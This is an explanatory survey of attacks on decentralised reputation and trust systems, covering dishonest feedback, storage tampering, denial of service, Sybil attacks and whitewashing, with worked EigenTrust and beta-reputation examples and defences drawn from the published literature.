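# Attacks on Reputation and Trust Systems in Multi-Agent Settings: Denial of Service, Storage Tampering and Dishonest Feedback

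## How decentralised reputation works and where it can be attacked

A reputation system gathers reports on how participants behaved in past dealings, turns the reports into a score for each participant, and supplies the scores to anyone deciding whom to deal with next. On eBay, one company stores the ratings, adds them up and shows the result to buyers. In a decentralised reputation system, the participants themselves, or a network of computers that no single party controls, store the ratings and work out the scores. Researchers built early versions for file-sharing networks and have since proposed others for supply chains, energy trading, vehicles and AI agents.

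An *agent* is any program, device or person that acts for itself or its owner and deals with others in a shared system. An agent that meets a stranger can often rely only on reports from other strangers, some of whom have reasons to lie. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, measure a system's success by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. An attacker can make these predictions less accurate by submitting false ratings (dishonest feedback) or by altering, deleting or inserting ratings in the stored record (storage tampering). An attacker can also stop the system from providing any predictions, often by overloading it (denial of service).

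### One rating, from dealing to decision

Suppose agent A pays a stranger, P, to convert a large file, and P sends back garbage. P is the *provider* and A is the *rater*. A files a report, called *feedback*, that rates P at, say, −1, where +1 would have meant satisfaction. A computer stores this feedback with earlier reports about P, and the same computer or another one combines them into P's *reputation score*. Agent B, which also needs a file converted, receives the score and uses it to decide whether to hire P. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues, 2021) divides a similar process into four steps: gathering information, calculating the score, propagating it and applying it.

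An example with invented numbers makes the three attacks easier to compare. Suppose P has 20 honest reports, 6 good and 14 bad. Its score is the share of good reports, which is 0.30. B hires nobody with a score below 0.75, so it should turn P down.

- **Dishonest feedback.** P arranges for 36 false good reports. That makes 42 good ones out of 56, which is exactly 0.75.
- **Storage tampering.** P controls the computer that holds the reports and deletes 12 of the bad ones. Six good reports out of 8 is also 0.75.
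- **Denial of service.** P floods that computer with requests until B's query gets no answer. B has a deadline and hires P without a score.

Dishonest feedback occurs when a report is made, and every later step can then work correctly on false input. In storage tampering, the attacker waits until A has filed its report, then changes either the stored reports before the calculation or the finished score before B reads it. Denial of service blocks the calculation or the delivery of the score. It is the least certain of the three attacks to work for P, because a cautious B would hire nobody until the scores were available again.

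A central operator can keep reputation records for years and audit them, but everyone has to trust it, and an intruder who takes it over can rewrite any score. It is also a single target for a flood of traffic. Spreading the work among participants removes that single target, but participants must then rely on strangers. In EigenTrust, a 2003 design for file-sharing networks, other peers calculate and keep each peer's score. Hoffman and colleagues consider this kind of distributed delivery inherently more open to manipulation. Designers usually compensate by having several peers hold copies of each score. A peer looking up a score asks several holders and takes, for example, the majority answer. The copies take up storage and add traffic, and they help only as long as the attacker does not control most of the holders.

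### Formulation, calculation, dissemination

Hoffman and colleagues divide every reputation system into three parts. The *formulation* is the mathematical rule that determines which reports count and how they combine into a number. The *calculation* is the procedure that implements the rule, for instance by querying a random set of peers and tallying their answers. The *dissemination* covers storing the results and sending them to the agents that use them.

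A reputation system's formulation, the rule it uses to compute reputation, limits how well the system can resist attack, because careful engineering cannot fix a rule that rewards lying. Even with a sound rule, the computation can be attacked. In EigenTrust, the rule is a single operation on a large matrix of ratings. No peer holds the whole matrix, so the peers approximate the operation together by exchanging messages. A dishonest peer can falsify its share of the computation even if every rating in the matrix is true.

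How a system calculates reputation also determines which lies are worth telling. A system that counts only good reports is immune to false bad ones, but it gives honest agents no way to warn each other about a cheat. If a system counts bad reports, its designers must choose how much weight to give each one. A low weight lets a bad provider cheat for longer before its score falls, while a high weight punishes cheats quickly but lets a small group of liars ruin an honest provider's score just as quickly.

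The survey groups attacks into five classes by what the attacker wants to do to the scores. The right-hand column below compares these classes with the three attacks on the path of a rating.

| Class | What the attacker does | Corresponding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promoting | Falsely raises its own score | Dishonest feedback; storage tampering if it alters its own score on the way to the reader |
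| Slandering | Files false reports to lower the scores of others | Dishonest feedback |
| Whitewashing | Escapes a bad record, often under a new identity | None of the three directly: the record stays as it was and the attacker leaves it behind |
| Orchestrated | Combines several strategies within a group | Any mixture |
| Denial of service | Prevents the calculation and dissemination of scores | Denial of service |

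The older terms for false feedback are *ballot stuffing*, which is false positive feedback that raises a score, and *bad-mouthing*, which is false negative feedback that lowers one. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey of markets and networks for data, uses both terms and treats ballot stuffing as self-promotion through coordinated action or through several accounts that one user controls.

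Storage tampering has no row in the table. Hoffman and colleagues mention it only in passing, as a means of self-promotion and as something a large group can do once it handles enough of the scores. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from the European Union's network security agency, lists the manipulation of reputation data, in storage or in transit, among threats to the underlying network. *Addressing Common Vulnerabilities of Reputation Systems for Electronic Commerce* (Yao, Ruohomaa and Xu, 2012) makes it a basic requirement that third parties cannot tamper with stored reputation and that the data is available when an agent has to decide. It lists the credibility of raters as a separate requirement. This separation is sensible because the two problems need largely different remedies. Signatures and spare copies protect a record from alteration whether or not the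 report in it is true.

One attack is hard to classify because it uses dishonest feedback to deny service. An honest provider with 18 good reports out of 20 has a score of 0.90, above the same cut-off of 0.75. Five false bad reports bring it to 18 out of 25, or 0.72, and B will no longer hire it. Getting a bad provider hired under this rule took 36 false reports. The honest provider has lost access to the market, just as if someone had cut its connection. In the first version of their survey, a 2007 technical report, Hoffman and colleagues counted this as denial of service. The 2009 version dropped it from the definition and kept only attacks that block the calculation and dissemination of scores. ENISA calls it "denial-of-reputation" and adds that the attacker may then demand payment to clean up the score. The 2009 definition is more useful to anyone building a defence, because extra servers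 would do nothing against this attack when every server would deliver the wrong score.

The survey's defences against denial of service itself are redundancy and randomness. If the system randomly picks which participants calculate and deliver a score, a group of attackers is less likely to control enough of them to block it. Distributed storage also has weak points, which designers of trust models often leave to others to address. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines a series of attacks and concedes that floods of traffic or resource-intensive requests remain a potential threat.

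### An attacker with valid credentials

Hoffman and colleagues assume that all attackers are insiders, meaning agents with legitimate access that can take part as the rules allow. This assumption is hard to avoid in a network that anyone may join. They also divide attackers by motive. Selfish attackers manipulate scores for their own gain, while malicious ones want to damage other agents or bring the system down.

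They attribute denial of service to malicious attackers, who are hard to defend against because they are not rational. But in their own example, a purely selfish attacker could also have reason to cause an outage. The example is a network that sends data along the most trustworthy paths. If the reputation system fails, the network may have to keep routing data without scores, and agents with terrible records can take part again and benefit.

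If raters authenticate their reports by signing them, an outsider cannot file a report in A's name, and whoever stores the report cannot change it unnoticed. But a signature only ties a report to the holder of a key. It does not show whether the file really arrived broken. ENISA makes the same distinction between "hard" security, which keeps attackers out and fails once they get past it, and "soft" security such as reputation, which lets everyone in and reacts to misbehaviour. Soft security exists to handle insiders, but here the insider attacks the reputation system itself.

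A stronger check is *proof of interaction*, which is evidence, such as a signed receipt, that the rater and provider dealt with each other. TrustGuard, a 2005 framework for protecting reputation systems, requires this proof with each report. This stops a lone agent from inventing dealings. It does much less against *collusion*, in which several agents coordinate to distort scores, because colluders can deal with each other. Their receipts are genuine, and they accumulate good reports faster than an honest agent could earn them. Researchers have observed this pattern in Maze, a file-sharing system.

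Colluders who rate almost nobody but each other stand out. However, finding a fully connected group of a given size in a network is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so systems use rules of thumb. Cleverer groups avoid this pattern. In an *oscillation attack*, they split into teams. One team behaves well to build up its scores, and uses its standing to slow the fall in the other team's scores while that team cheats. When the cheating team's scores are too low to be useful, the teams swap roles. Two members can also collude without any dealings the system can see, by bad-mouthing each other's critics.

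### One party under many names

In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities and uses them as if they were independent agents, which makes collusion easier. The 36 false reports that P needed might come from 36 accomplices, or from P itself under 36 names. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that identities are essentially free when each is only a public key. Sybil attacks also happen in practice, for example through fake feedback in ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents.

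Douceur's classic paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an *entity*, the actual party at the far end of a connection, from the *identity* it presents. An identity made from a public key is unforgeable and persists across messages, so a recipient can check whether two messages come from the same key. However, the recipient cannot tell from the keys alone whether two identities belong to the same entity.

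Without a trusted authority, an agent can test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for. To test them, it sets a task that one machine could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur shows that an attacker with, for example, 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 members. The agent must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass one test, then reuse its machine to pass the next under a new name, as often as it likes.

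Vouching is no safer, because if the agent accepts anyone vouched for by *q* members, *q* attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones. If the honest members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can obtain about |*C*|/*q* identities, where |*C*| is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that is 100 identities. Douceur proves these results in a model that favours the defender, in which messages always arrive and floods of traffic cannot happen. He concludes that only a logically central authority can guarantee one identity per entity in a large system, unless one assumes a level of resource equality and coordination that no such system has.

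This result is about counting identities, which a reputation system may not need to do. Yao and colleagues require only that extra identities not bring unlimited extra influence, either because the scoring rule gives them none or because each identity costs as much as the influence it brings is worth. Prost cites a theorem by Cheng and Friedman that no *symmetric* rule, one whose results do not depend on which identity is which, is immune to Sybil attacks. An attacker can build a replica of the whole honest network out of fake identities, and a symmetric rule has to give the replica's best member the same score as the original's. Some asymmetric rules resist these attacks by calculating scores outward from agents the user already trusts, so a replica with no ratings from those agents gains nothing. However, someone has to choose the trusted agents, and an attacker who compromises one of them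 can do a great deal of harm.

Restricting membership offers only limited protection against participants with multiple identities. *ReputationChain* (2026) deals with supply chains, where every member is registered and works under contract, but it still allows for the possibility that one company controls several valid identities through subsidiaries or affiliated accounts.

### What cheap identities cost the honest

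In *whitewashing*, an agent cheats until its reputation is ruined, then abandons that identity and returns under a new one. It needs only one new identity at a time. The attack works best when the score counts only bad reports, because a newcomer then has the same score as an established agent that has never cheated. The simple defence is to distrust all newcomers, but this penalises the honest ones, who are the majority.

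*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a game-theoretic model to study the losses this distrust causes. In each round the players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round a fraction α of the players leaves for good and new players take their places. Everyone can look up the full and accurate history of every identity.

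If players cannot change identities, cooperation is easy to sustain. Everybody cheats against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, so players gain nothing by misbehaving, and they average 1 point per round, the best possible. If players can change identities freely, this no longer works, because a player can cheat, take a new name and meet with cooperation again. In theory, the whole group could still sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but one mistake or one vandal would then end all cooperation.

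What survives is a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with a veteran, and the veteran cheats it some of the time. Starting again under a new name now costs something, so veterans keep the names they have. The average payoff in a large population with rare mistakes is

1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, for an average stay of ten rounds, this comes to about 0.95, a loss of 5 per cent. If a quarter leave each round, the loss is about 14 per cent. The loss is largest where agents come and go quickly, because a short-lived agent spends a larger share of its time as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, as long as mistakes happen occasionally and α is below 0.3.

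The model makes the favourable assumption that the public history is always true. The loss therefore comes from free identities alone, without any false ratings or tampering with stored ones.

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways around it. An entry fee makes new names expensive without mistreating anyone, but because agents differ in wealth, a fee high enough to stop a rich agent from discarding names will keep some poor ones out. Even the best fee may exclude some poor agents and still let some rich ones discard their names. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can obtain only once for a given community. Agents without one are distrusted, so everyone has a reason to get one and then protect the reputation of the name attached to it. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature protects members' privacy by letting the issuer certify a name without learning what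 it is. The issuer must still know who has already received a certificate, which makes it the kind of trusted central authority that Douceur found every large system needs.

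## EigenTrust: colluding raters and scores kept by other peers

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, anyone could offer files under any name, and many of the files were decoys that had been tampered with or did not work. An attacker could produce unlimited decoys, so identifying the computers that supplied them made more sense than identifying the files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents an algorithm designed to do this.

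EigenTrust gives every *peer*, a computer that both downloads from others and uploads to them, a single score that the whole network shares. The design needs a few *pre-trusted peers*, which the network's founders vouch for in advance. These peers have a much smaller role than the central authority that Douceur thought necessary, because they only give the calculation a fixed starting point and do not certify anybody's identity.

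### From single ratings to a shared score

After a download, peer *i* rates the uploader *j* at +1 if the file is good, and at −1 if it is a decoy or the transfer breaks off. The running total is *i*'s local trust in *j*:

sᵢⱼ = good downloads − bad downloads.

A liar could simply claim a total of one million for an accomplice. EigenTrust therefore sets negative totals to zero and divides each remaining total by the sum of everything that *i* has given out:

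cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0).

Every peer now has one unit of trust to share out. A liar with a single accomplice gives it that one unit, whether the claimed total was one or one million. Bad-mouthing also becomes nearly useless, because a liar can withhold its own trust from an honest peer but cannot cancel trust that others have given.

The rule loses some information. Peer *i* gives a score of zero both to a peer that has sent it twenty decoys and to a peer it has never met. *EigenTrust++* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) adds that a provider with 10,000 good uploads and 9,980 bad ones gets the same local total as one with 20 good uploads and none bad.

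Peer *i* has met only a few others, so it asks the peers it trusts for their opinions and weights each opinion by its own trust in the peer that gave it. Its trust in a stranger *k* is then

tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ cⱼₖ.

This step assumes that peers who supply good files also report honestly. Asking friends of friends means multiplying by the same table of ratings, *C*, once more. After enough multiplications, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, no matter which peers it asked first. This list is the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives EigenTrust its name.

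A peer's score can also be understood as the share of time that a visitor spends there while wandering through the network, moving from peer *i* to peer *j* with probability cᵢⱼ. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in much the same way. Colluders can get high scores by giving trust only to each other, because a visitor who reaches one of them never leaves the group.

Pre-trusted peers provide the way out. At every step the visitor returns to one of them with probability *a*, a constant between 0 and 1:

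t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a) Cᵀ t⁽ᵏ⁾ + a p.

t⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of scores after *k* rounds, and Cᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, so that each peer collects the trust that others give it. The calculation starts from the list *p*, which gives each pre-trusted peer an equal share and everyone else zero. A peer that trusts no one is treated as trusting the pre-trusted peers. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

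### Two colluders among four peers

Suppose a network has two honest peers, G1 and G2, and two colluders, M1 and M2. G2 has received good files only from G1. G1 gives 0.9 of its trust to G2 and 0.1 to M1, which once sent it a good file. M1 and M2 give all their trust to each other.

Without a pre-trusted peer, each of the four peers starts with a score of 0.25. In the first round, G1 passes 0.025 to M1, and the honest pair never gets it back. The pair's combined score falls by a tenth every two rounds, reaching 17 per cent of all trust after 20 rounds and eventually zero.

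The table compares this outcome with the scores when G1 is pre-trusted.

| Peer | No pre-trusted peer | G1 pre-trusted, a = 0.1 | G1 pre-trusted, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| G2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| M1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The colluders drop from all of the trust to a third or a fifth of it, which is still a lot for one good file. A short calculation shows why. In each round a closed group loses a fraction *a* of its trust to the pre-trusted peers, and it gains (1 − a) times whatever outsiders give its members. The two amounts balance when

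group's total score = ((1 − a)/a) × trust received from outsiders.

With a = 0.1, the multiplier is 9. G1 gives M1 a tenth of its own score of 0.37, or 0.037, and nine times that is 0.33. With a = 0.2, the multiplier is only 4. If M1 had never sent G1 a good file, the colluders would receive no trust from outside their group and score zero. Without a pre-trusted peer, they would have kept the half they started with.

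A group of colluders therefore needs some trust from honest peers, which the calculation then multiplies. Some later uses of the algorithm lack the protection of a pre-trusted set. *EigenBench* (2025), in which language models judge one another's answers, starts all models with equal scores instead. Its table of trust contains no zeros, so no group can trap the visitor permanently, but the calculation has no step that returns the visitor to a judge known to be honest.

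### Four attacks in simulation

Kamvar and colleagues tested the design in a simulated network with 60 ordinary good peers and 3 pre-trusted ones. In the two simplest attacks, they added malicious peers to make up between 0 and 70 per cent of the network, in steps of 10 percentage points. They put the malicious peers in a strong position by connecting them to the ten best-connected peers and having them answer a large share of all queries. Good peers also sent out a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

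A downloading peer chose its source at random from the peers offering the file, with chances proportional to their scores. One time in ten, it chose a peer with a score of zero so that newcomers could earn a reputation. Always choosing the peer with the highest score worked badly even without attackers. In a test with 20 good peers, one peer was on its way to serving nearly every request it could answer.

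The attacks go by letters:

- **Model A.** Malicious peers act alone. They always send decoys, and they give good ratings to anyone who sends them a decoy.
- **Model B.** They know each other and form a ring in which each gives all its trust to the next. They still send only decoys.
- **Model C.** They form the same ring but send good files part of the time, as camouflage.
- **Model D.** They split into two teams. *Spies* send only good files and give all their trust to the second team, which sends only decoys.

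Under model A, about 10 per cent of downloads were bad with EigenTrust running, and many of those came from honest mistakes. The ring in model B gained the attackers almost nothing. With 40 per cent of peers malicious, choosing sources by score instead of blindly cut the share of bad downloads from about 87 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Attackers did more damage when they camouflaged themselves by supplying some good files. The researchers tested this in model C with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, varying the share of good files that the attackers supplied. Bad downloads peaked at 28 per cent, when half of the attackers' files were good. To do this much damage, the attackers had to supply the network with many good files.

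With spies (model D), attackers needed fewer good uploads to spread the same number of bad files. In a network of 63 good peers and 40 malicious ones, 500 good uploads led to about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 under model C. Kamvar and colleagues therefore expected attackers to prefer model D, though EigenTrust still did better than choosing peers at random in every split between spies and other malicious peers that they tried.

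They reported model D as counts of files, so it is hard to compare with the other attacks. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues reran all four attacks on the same kind of simulator in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2007), with 100 good peers, 5 pre-trusted peers and an honest error rate of 2 per cent. The table gives the share of downloads that were bad under plain EigenTrust.

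| Malicious peers | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 23% |
| 25% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 14% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% |

With spies, attackers who make up a tenth of the network do as much harm as camouflaged attackers who make up half of it.

Kamvar and colleagues also described two attacks without simulating them. In model E, a Sybil attack, one party floods the network with new identities and discards each one after it sends one decoy file. These identities can take over the one-in-ten chance reserved for unknown peers, outnumbering honest newcomers so heavily that the newcomers are rarely picked. Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring some human effort to create each identity, such as reading distorted text from an image. In model F, a peer behaves well 99 times and sends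 a virus the hundredth time. EigenTrust has no defence against this, because one bad file in a hundred hardly changes the peer's score.

### Why spies do the most damage

EigenTrust uses the same number to measure how good a peer's files are and how much its ratings should count. A spy can therefore share good files to make its dishonest ratings count more.

The multiplier from the four-peer example shows what each attack gains. In models A and B, honest peers soon give the attackers no trust, so there is almost nothing to multiply. In model C the attackers earn some trust, but every decoy cancels a good file in the same victim's running total, so those who send more decoys than good files eventually lose all of it. Spies never send decoys, so honest peers' trust in them keeps growing. The peers that send decoys get all their trust from the spies and need none from honest peers. When a victim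 rates a decoy at −1, the victim's own trust in the sender drops to zero, but the trust from the spies does not change.

Later comparisons also found this weakness, with one partial exception. Novotný and Zavoral (2014), in *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives*, simulated 200 peers, 80 of them malicious. Plain collusion against EigenTrust produced no bad downloads, but spies made 55 per cent of downloads bad. In the last simulated hour, they caused 323 bad downloads, compared with 297 in a network with no trust system. The spies had to perform only one genuine service for every ten bogus ones. When they also rated outsiders truthfully, 63 per cent of downloads were bad.

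EigenTrust was not unusually weak in that comparison. The most effective attack on each of three other systems, H-Trust, PeerTrust and WTR, made between 70 and 73 per cent of downloads bad. Only BubbleTrust, which Novotný and Zavoral designed themselves, kept bad downloads below 30 per cent under every attack. EigenTrust had an advantage as the only system with pre-trusted peers.

West, Kannan and colleagues report the exception in *An Evaluation Framework for Reputation Management Systems*. In their "malicious gateway" attack, which works like model D, one group shares good files and lies in its ratings to send others towards the decoys. The attack badly damaged EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers, but adding them largely repaired the damage. The result was probably milder because honest peers in this simulator always took the highest-ranked source available, so they rarely chose a decoy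 peer with a middling score. Under the proportional rule of 2003, a group with a third of the trust gets roughly a third of the downloads. Always taking the best source concentrates uploads on a few peers, a drawback Kamvar and colleagues had noticed. When West and colleagues set no limits on bandwidth, a fifth of the users handled 90 per cent of all uploads.

To detect the spies directly, Donato and colleagues first ran EigenTrust backwards from the pre-trusted peers, following ratings from the rated peer to the rater. Spies and decoy peers never rate honest peers, so this backward walk never reaches them, and the system can set their scores to zero. Attackers can respond by giving some trust to honest peers, but that leaves less trust for the decoy team. When half the network was malicious and attackers did this, 36 per cent of downloads under plain EigenTrust were bad, compared with 56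 per cent under model D.

A second method, which calculates two further numbers for each peer, worked better. *Badness* adds up the negative opinions about a peer, each weighted by the reputation of the peer that holds it. *Dishonesty* adds up the badness of all the peers that a given peer has endorsed. A spy has zero badness but high dishonesty, because it vouches for peers that everyone else complains about. Combined with EigenTrust, the two numbers cut bad downloads under model D to between 2 and 3 per cent, even with 70 per cent of peers malicious. Honest peers can also endorse a peer that turns out to be bad, so the cut-offs must be set to avoid punishing them. The simplest cut-off, the network average, punished many good peers when attackers were few. Careful tuning kept such errors below 3 per cent, but a real network would have to tune its cut-offs without knowing which peers are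 attackers. Donato and colleagues also left open what happens when colluders bad-mouth honest peers, which matters more once negative opinions count.

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, also criticise EigenTrust for not penalising peers that vouch for a cheat. In RepuLink, their alternative, a bad rating also lowers the scores of those who endorsed the offender, and of those who endorsed the endorsers, by a smaller amount at each step. In a small demonstration, two participants each had 60 per cent good ratings. The one that had endorsed a reliable participant scored about 0.87, while the one that had endorsed an unreliable participant scored about 0.60.

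They also tested how well RepuLink and EigenTrust tell high-reputation users from low-reputation ones, using ratings from two Bitcoin marketplaces. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, RepuLink scored 0.83 and 0.84, and EigenTrust scored 0.75 and 0.67. However, the correct answers came from the marketplaces' own ratings, so the comparison shows little about how well either system resists dishonest ratings.

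Ordinary dishonesty can do similar harm without spies. Fan and colleagues let peers that supplied good files misreport some of their dealings, for example out of jealousy. When these peers misreported 40 per cent of the time and 10 to 30 per cent of the network was malicious, EigenTrust led to more bad downloads than choosing at random.

### Keeping scores out of their owners' hands

All of these simulations assume that peers calculate scores correctly. In the simplest distributed version, each peer calculates and reports its own score, so a dishonest peer can easily falsify it. EigenTrust therefore has several other peers, called *score managers*, calculate and report each peer's score, and a majority vote settles any disagreement between them.

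A peer's managers must be easy for anyone to find but hard for the peer itself to choose. EigenTrust uses a *distributed hash table*, which lets many computers share one large index without a central server. A hash function maps any text to a position in an imaginary space, always the same position for the same text, and each peer is responsible for one region of that space. Anyone can find the managers of peer 1 by applying three different hash functions to its identifier, such as its internet address and port number. If the three positions fall in the regions of peers 2, 3 and 6, those peers are the managers. A manager that leaves the network passes its records to a neighbour, and the table keeps spare copies in case a manager fails without warning.

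Suppose a share *q* of all peers is malicious and the hash functions pick managers at random. With three managers, the attackers control the majority if they hold two or three of the positions:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

At q = 0.2 this is 0.104. The table compares three managers with nine, where the attackers need at least five.

| Malicious share of the network | Corrupt majority, 3 managers | Corrupt majority, 9 managers |
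|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |

In a network of 1,000 peers with 200 attackers, the attackers would control about 104 scores if each peer had three managers, and about 20 if each had nine. Using nine managers would mean storing and updating three times as many copies. Adding managers helps a great deal when attackers are a small minority, helps much less when they are a large minority, and gives them control of more scores when they are the majority.

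A falsified score also affects other scores, because the calculation weights each peer's ratings by that peer's score. Managers who inflate an accomplice's score therefore also raise the scores of the peers the accomplice recommends.

Kamvar and colleagues warn that a collective with more than 40 per cent of the network could influence the scores through the majority vote. They thought a single collective of that size unlikely unless one party created it through a Sybil attack, and again suggested a charge for entry. Their simulation leaves out this risk because it assumes that every score is calculated correctly. The good performance with 50, 60 and 70 per cent malicious peers therefore shows how well the scoring rule works if the scores are calculated and stored correctly. The table shows that the problem starts well below 40 per cent. With three managers and 20 per cent malicious peers,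 one score in ten can already be falsified.

The design has two further protections, and colluders can get around both. A manager does not learn whose score it is calculating, which should stop it from favouring an accomplice. But anyone who knows a peer's identifier can find its managers, so a colluder can look up its own managers and tell any accomplices among them which score is the colluder's. Newcomers also cannot choose their position in the table, so they cannot become their own managers. But if the identifier includes something its owner can change, such as a port number, an attacker could try one port after another before joining, until most of its managers were accomplices. If a fifth of the network's peers were accomplices, this would take about 10 tries with three managers and about 50 with nine.

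Kamvar and colleagues regard secure storage as a separate problem and say their scoring rule could run on other storage schemes. Because the managers are spread across the whole network, an attacker has no small, fixed group of score keepers to flood, as there is with the directory authorities of the anonymity network Tor. Under model D, though, nine honest managers would agree on a misleading score.

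### When a pre-trusted peer fails

EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted peers being honest. Kamvar and colleagues say that none of these peers may belong to a malicious collective, and advise choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They left how to choose them to later research.

Under the update formula, a collective that gives trust only to its own members has a total score at least equal to its share of the pre-trusted peers, whatever the value of *a*. With three pre-trusted peers, as in the 2003 simulations, an attacker who takes over one of them gets at least a third of all the trust in the network. In the four-peer example, making M1 pre-trusted alongside G1 raises the colluders' total from 33 to 67 per cent when *a* = 0.1. A shorter list of pre-trusted peers is easier to check, but taking over one of them gives an attacker more trust. West and colleagues mention this kind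 of takeover, for example through malware, as a question for future work.

West and colleagues also suggest that malicious peers could identify the pre-trusted ones and always send them good files, an attack that may not require taking over anything. Something close to this happened by accident when *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (2007), by Lian, Zhang and colleagues, applied EigenTrust to real records. Maze was a Chinese network that rewarded uploads with points, and some users traded files back and forth to collect points. The logs covered one month, more than 161,000 users and 32 million transfers. The researchers picked ten well-known users as pre-trusted, set *a* to 0.1 and measured trust by the amount of data downloaded.

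They then looked up 14 users already identified as likely colluders. Several had high scores. One, whom the paper calls Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, of which 29 went to colluding partners. But a pre-trusted user had once downloaded 734 kilobytes from him, less than a typical song. That one transfer raised Larry's score about eightfold and moved him from 1,905th place to 334th. A smaller *a* lowered his score because it gave less weight to the pre-trusted users. By the earlier formula, though, a smaller *a* also increases the multiplier for any closed group that receives trust from elsewhere, so no value of *a* solves both problems.

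The same test penalised honest users, because a campus that shares mostly within itself produces much the same pattern of trust as a ring of colluders. "Wayne" had supplied files to 722 others, most of them at his own university. The university's users downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside and uploaded only 172 gigabytes in return, so they received little trust from outside, and Wayne and his neighbours got low scores.

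Maze did not use EigenTrust, so its colluders were trying to collect points and had no reason to win over pre-trusted users. Colluders who knew about EigenTrust could probably have done better. On the other hand, some of the errors may come from using amounts of data, which are a cruder signal than ratings of good and bad files.

Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012), in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, trace both kinds of error to EigenTrust ranking peers near the pre-trusted ones above peers further away. Attackers can exploit this by getting close to pre-trusted peers, while honest communities at a distance lose out. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) also consider it a major drawback that the algorithm rewards pre-trusted agents and penalises the rest. Chiluka and colleagues propose a version in which each user chooses trusted peers from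 their own social network. In their simulations, it did better than the original against a range of attacks. An attacker who wins over one user's friends distorts the scores that user sees but has much less effect on the scores everyone else sees. However, each peer no longer has a single shared score, because two users with different friends can get different scores for the same peer.

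## TRAVOS: discounting raters who have misled before

In EigenTrust, a spy's dishonest ratings carry weight because the spy supplies good files. TRAVOS, a 2006 trust model for software agents, ignores how good a rater's own services are and looks only at whether its earlier reports turned out to be accurate. It builds on the beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) introduced in *The Beta Reputation System*:

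score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

A provider with no reports scores 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad scores 0.8. The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming, before any reports arrive, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each report updates those likelihoods, producing a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each success rate is. The score is the mean of this distribution. More reports usually make the curve narrower and the score more certain.

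The formula gives false reports the same weight as honest ones. A provider with 2 good and 8 bad reports scores 3/12, or 0.25. If it adds 20 invented good reports, it scores 23/32, or 0.72. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other.

### Dropping raters who disagree with the majority

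Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to the beta score in 2004. The filter fits a beta distribution to each rater's reports and cuts off the lowest and highest 1 per cent. If the provider's overall score falls outside the remaining range, the filter drops that rater. For example, a rater who has reported seven good dealings and one bad has a range of about 0.45 to 0.98.

Suppose four raters each file ten reports on a provider that always cheats. Each honest rater files ten bad reports, which gives a range of 0 to 0.34, while each liar files ten good ones, which gives a range of 0.66 to 1.

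| Liars among the four | Score from all reports | Who the filter drops | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | The liar | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Everyone | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.74 | The honest rater | 0.97 |

The filter works well against one liar, but when there are three, it removes the only honest rater and raises the cheat's score from 0.74 to 0.97. Taking the median of all ratings also depends on an honest majority.

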